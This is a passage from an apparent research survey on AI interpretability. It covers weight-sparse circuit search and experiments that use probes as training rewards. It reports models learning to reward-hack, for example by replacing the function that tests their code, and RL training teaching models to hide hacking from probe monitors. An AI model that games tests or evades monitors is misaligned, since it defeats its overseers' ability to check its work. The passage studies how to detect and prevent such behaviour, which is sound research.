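In the clearest example, the model completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori ran the search using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs found that wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been using the rule. In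 another test, the search found a circuit for a nonsense task that the model never learned, answering "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. The circuit had about 30 parts and was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 parts.

LayerNorm was again part of the problem. Removing most of a network shrinks its activations, and the final LayerNorm scales up whatever is left, so a few parts that originally contributed very little can determine the output. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

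Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The criticism may also apply less to the original paper, because Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of their average. Drori had switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. This is a small case of Goodhart's law in which the researcher optimizes the explanation rather than the network. The bracket prediction is stronger than the other evidence here because Gao and colleagues tested it on the whole model, where the search could not have created the effect. A commenter proposed a tougher search, in which an adversary chooses which unwanted parts to switch off to try to make the circuit fail.

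### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

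They tested the rule by restoring the deleted weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to undo at least 75% of the damage from the deletion this way, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, to exclude rules that worked only because they were vague. They then scored each rule again on ten samples of new text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

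| Model | Text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the ordinary model's on the original text and more than six times on new text. If sparsity had only made the model look clearer, the gap should have narrowed on new text.

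Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules are based on a few neighbouring words and can't easily capture, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to raise the pass rate. That would make the pass rate another proxy, when it is now one of the few independent checks on these models.

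### The limits of scale

These results all come from small models. Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One of the researchers later called the cost estimate quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all. This researcher doubts the method will ever be as efficient as standard training, but thinks a readable model as capable as GPT-3 would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

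Readable networks might also help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. They found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed it, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

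*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists scale as an unsolved problem for weight-sparse training. It also describes a method that needs less compute: fine-tuning an existing language model until each attention head draws on only a few positions in the text. The model's performance stays close to the original, which suggests that much of the ordinary attention pattern was redundant. But this method simplifies only the movement of information between positions and does not reduce superposition in the MLP layers.

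### Whether crude guesses make progress

The author who commented on the cost also gave the most direct reply to Wentworth. If designers had to guess most of the natural ontology correctly before learning anything, crude constraints would produce nothing useful, yet two of them seem to have worked. The first is behind sparse autoencoders, which assume that only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers train such an autoencoder on the activations $a$ of a finished model, so that

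$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are a large set of learned directions, or features, and only a few of the numbers $f_i$ are nonzero. The commenter argues that this could easily have turned up random sparse garbage, but that the features look closer to the true concepts than neurons do. Weight-sparse training adds the assumption that concepts interact sparsely too, and behaviours that used to require a huge tangle of features now have simple circuits. Designers can therefore add constraints one at a time and see whether the model becomes easier to understand.

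*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) weakens the first half of this argument. The researchers trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used its description to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. So a feature can be easy to describe because the same words recur in the text, even when the network has learned nothing.

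Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should. In the random models, later features still responded mostly to one word or a few. Sparse autoencoders therefore probably do find learned concepts, but a high readability score isn't enough to show this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, which also complicates the comparison with neurons. The commenter's case is stronger for weight-sparse models, because they have been compared with an ordinary model and their explanations have passed some tests on new inputs.

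A second commenter had never tried limiting the number of nonzero weights because they expected such limits to fit networks poorly, but they thought the results were perhaps better than predicted. Wentworth could answer that he accepted the sparsity in Sophisticus's proposal but objected to the details. Yet Gao and colleagues also had to choose many details, including how to remove weights and how quickly, and they made progress without evidence that ruled out every alternative.

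### Light and heavy constraints

Another commenter said that a light interpretability constraint leaves a network almost as messy as before, while a heavy one cripples it by removing the flexibility that makes deep learning work. The commenter thought that designers might still find a useful setting in between, learn from the resulting model, and apply the lessons to less crippled ones.

Both experiments show this trade-off. SoLU reduced performance until the LayerNorm let superposition back in. Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. The trade-off isn't completely rigid, since they could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

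Weight-sparse training takes an enormous amount of compute partly because the training procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive and doesn't use software that takes advantage of the zeros. So the compute alone doesn't show that sparsity is the wrong guess, even if wrong guesses hurt performance and right ones help, as this commenter also argued. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post, describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method, but one worth accepting because the method makes the circuits so clean.

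### Concepts the designer didn't expect

The evidence that best fits Wentworth's view comes from a commenter who spent several months designing a readable language model for bacterial DNA. Trial and error produced many neurons with clear meanings, enough for the tool the researcher wanted to build, but the researcher could never have guessed the concepts in advance. For example, the researcher had hoped for one neuron each for CRP and FNR, two DNA patterns that are each 22 letters long, but instead found groups of neurons, each active at a single position within the patterns.

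The most helpful tool was an image showing how similar the model's activations are at every pair of positions in a sequence. The post *Weird Features in Protein LLMs* applies this technique to a model of proteins. In an alpha helix, a common coiled shape, the image shows diagonal stripes that repeat every seven amino acids. The model seems to represent the helix by this repeating pattern, which an autoencoder would break up into many separate features. The DNA researcher concluded that designers get no useful feedback unless they can see some of a model's structure without assuming it beforehand. This supports Wentworth's emphasis on looking, though the researcher evidently had enough feedback to improve the design for months. The images also have a weakness that resembles Heap and colleagues' finding. A protein that contains the same section twice would produce a stripe even if the model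 assigned random numbers to each distinct short stretch of amino acids.

Either strand of DNA determines the other, so the researcher constrained the DNA model to treat both readings of a sequence consistently. Models with this constraint trained far more quickly, as expected from the argument about correct guesses. But unconstrained models had learned many features that were the same for both strands, and the constrained ones never seemed to. The researcher doubted that sparse activations or the similarity images would have revealed the symmetry in an unconstrained model to anyone who wasn't already looking for it.

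## Experiments that use interpretability tools as a reward

Developers can also use an interpretability tool's output to train a model without changing its architecture. How they use the output affects how easily training can make the tool unreliable.

### How a probe connects to training

The most direct design puts a probe's score in the loss, which researchers call sending gradients through the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this design against harmful and dishonest answers. With a single probe, the loss is

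$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

$h_t$ is the model's activations at token $t$, and the probe's score $z(h_t)$ is positive when it detects harm. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one that scores below −1 adds nothing. The last term discourages the model from changing its predictions on ordinary prompts. Any shift in the activations that takes a token's score below −1 removes that token's contribution to the sum, whether or not the text becomes less harmful.

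Using the probe's score only as a reward in reinforcement learning puts less pressure on the activations, but still some, because the weights that make a rewarded answer more likely also affect the activations the probe reads. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that such training can still teach a model to hide reward hacking from a probe.

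Reading from a frozen copy of the model removes this route. Suppose the model writes a text $y$, and a probe $p$ reads either the activations of the model in training, $h_\theta(y)$, or those of the original model, $h_0(y)$:

$$P_{\text{live}} = p\big(h_\theta(y)\big), \qquad P_{\text{frozen}} = p\big(h_0(y)\big)$$

A probe on a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing something different. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate tasks, uses a frozen copy for this reason. But the new text may be better, or it may score higher only because the probe scores it wrongly, as can happen with any reward model.

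Retraining the probe as the model changes keeps it accurate for the current model, though Nanda worries more about this design than about a fixed probe.

### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe the experiment, which used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Checking every claim with a larger model and a web search would be too expensive to repeat throughout training. The researchers instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of examples once, and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The system has four stages:

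1. A probe marks the parts of an answer that make factual claims.
2. Another probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. When a claim looks false, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
4. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their grades go into the reward.

The grading probes ran on the frozen copy. The researchers multiplied the probes' grades by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma, which acted as a judge, to discourage strange text.

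The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 disappeared because corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate, and 13 because the corrections and retractions resolved more errors than they added. This result also relied on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%, so training accounts for at most about half of the 58% reduction.

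The grading probes still worked after training. They selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, though the researchers checked this on only one training run. The probes in the first two stages, which supplied no reward, detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Gemma made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims.

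Gemini graded both the probes' training examples and the final answers, so the result could partly reflect errors that Gemini misses. Prasad and colleagues audited Gemini's labels by hand, which makes this less worrying. They estimate that the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818 and would have cost $344,064 if Gemini had graded everything.

Goodfire supplies interpretability tools to customers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful in training. Its *Features as Rewards* advertises a platform for designing models, but also calls the survival of the probes "only a first data point".

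Goodfire presents the experiment as an early case of intentional design, the use of interpretability to choose what a model learns from each piece of data. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in pirate speech. Normal training would teach the model both. Goodfire breaks the update into labelled features, so that a developer could keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire concludes that developers shouldn't work against what the training data teach, and concedes that naively sending gradients through a probe makes the probe useless. It suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with different ones that need more. Goodfire acknowledges that the test may still not be independent,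 because many tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts.

### Reward hacking in a coding model

Reward hacking on programming problems is easier to measure than hallucination, because a program can check whether the model cheated. Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared several ways of preventing it in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. A correct solution earned 3 points and properly formatted code earned 0.5, but a loophole let the model replace the function that tested its answer. Before the experiment's training, the model tried this in only 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole, and the resulting models hacked 79% of the time.

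The researchers trained a probe on examples of this kind of cheating. Its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest answer 99% of the time. They used it either to subtract 3 points from flagged answers or to drop those answers from the update, which they call screening. With the penalty, hacking fell to 0% in all three runs, although the probe's accuracy during training was only 80%. With screening, the model learned to hack in one of three runs.

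The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems. Models trained with the probe became better at coding than those trained with another language model as judge. Across all the monitors, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties at equal monitor accuracy. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during the runs that ended in hacking but changed little in the others.

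The probe outperformed a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, which allowed 15% hacking on average. The rewards help explain why 90% wasn't enough. A hack escapes the penalty one time in ten, so on average it earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest wrong answer normally earns 0.5. If the model solves a fraction $s$ of problems honestly and the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of its honest attempts, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 0.3$ on average. This is more than the 0.8 earned by cheating with a 90% chance of getting caught only if $s$ is above 20%, which is roughly the share of training problems the model could solve at the start. On the harder problems, cheating earned more than honest attempts.

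The follow-up by Wong and colleagues was much less encouraging. They did ten runs per setting, using a probe trained on other kinds of data. Most runs with the probe penalty still learned to hack, and coding performance ended slightly below where it started. When they trained a probe on cheating from three unmonitored runs, it completely prevented hacking in repeats of those runs. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, although its readings became less reliable there. The 2025 success therefore probably depended on having examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

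A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, whose errors were random and so couldn't be amplified by training, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also put more pressure on the monitor, and at the highest setting 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all runs on the hard problems but in 60% of runs on an easier set, which fits Nanda's point about easy problems.

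Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks, using a more sensitive probe, easier problems and screening. In medical chat, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by 22.4 points to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In writing biographies, where the hack was to add false details, it fell by only 9 points. The biography probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the task. An earlier workshop abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that the improved methods eliminated hacking. The November paper reports that no method eliminated it without some loss of performance.

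Examples from the same task may not always be necessary, however. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a detector from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. One sentence in each pair described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly, and the average difference between their activations gave a "shortcut" direction. For each group of attempts at a problem, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations $z$ each attempt's shortcut score was above the group's average. If $z$ was positive, they changed the reward $r$ to

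$$r' = r\left(1-\frac{2}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

This makes the reward negative. For instance, an attempt that earned 3.5 points and had a $z$ of 1 would receive about −1.6.

In a similar coding environment, this reduced hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini then solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly, up from 1.2% without the intervention and close to the 15.2% it reached when trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang also found that reinforcement learning hardly changed the shortcut direction, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. It matters more whether the direction survives when a model is trained against it.

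### Updating the probe as the model changes

Sending gradients through a frozen probe failed in the way its critics predicted. In the harmful-answer experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially.

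They also trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty, using updated probes. Its score on an honesty test, which checks whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several probes together. They picked the best version of each model using the same test, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated.

Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models still detected both properties, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as for the original models. This is evidence against Nanda's worry that repeated retraining would make a model harder to probe, at least for this kind of probe and this amount of training.

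But the models almost never refused harmful requests outright. They often produced garbled text or changed the subject, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss trained them to avoid certain activations but didn't specify what a good answer would be. The honesty training had no such side effect, and the model challenged false premises in coherent prose.

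### Good predictors that made bad rewards

A probe can judge existing answers almost perfectly and still be a terrible reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine a few numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.982 whether the answer would be right. When the model wrote 16 answers and the probe chose one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

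The students then made the probe's score the only reward. Their first run started from a model that they had already trained with an exact checker:

| Training step | Average probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

After 20 steps, the score had risen with no loss of accuracy. But by the end of the run, accuracy had fallen by 25 points, or 31 if only the first answer in each response counts. In a second run, which started from a less trained model, accuracy fell by 22 points.

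The probe had learned partly from style. Correct answers in its training data tended to come with orderly reasoning and phrases such as "step by step", and too few wrong answers were written this way for the probe to separate style from correctness. The second run learned to produce this style in every response, whether or not the arithmetic was right.

Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the checker alone, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Using the probe this way is safe but requires an exact checker, which isn't available for the tasks where developers most need a probe.

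*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a workshop study of a robot-control model, found a similar gap without any training. The researchers generated candidate sequences of movements and picked those that most activated sparse autoencoder features associated with success. The selected sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones on this internal reward, but the robot completed only one of four tasks with either. The original model completed all four, and the researchers' own method of generating candidates completed three. The higher internal reward brought no visible benefit, though four trials are too few to estimate a success rate and the original model had no room to improve.

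### Why some of the experiments worked

The frozen copy can't fully explain Goodfire's success, though Goodfire credits it. The Stanford students also ran the probe on a separate copy, although they replaced it with the latest version of the model each round. The style their model exploited was in the text itself, so a permanently frozen copy would probably have rewarded it too. Stopping early alone doesn't explain Goodfire's success either, since it trained for 360 steps and the Stanford run went wrong within 60.

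A bigger difference may be how easily the model could earn the reward honestly. Gemma could retract a claim when it didn't know the right answer, while the Stanford model had to get better at arithmetic, which was harder than writing in an orderly style. Goodfire had also trained its grading probes on good and bad examples of the same kind of corrections they would later grade. Wong and colleagues similarly benefited from using examples of the specific cheating they targeted, though Wu and Tang's result shows that a more general detector can sometimes help.

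These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and a more capable model might satisfy a probe in ways these models couldn't. The researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to change and could measure it without the probe. Developers who train against a probe for general dishonesty in a model that does many kinds of work won't have an exact checker for most of that work, so a run like the Stanford one could appear successful throughout.
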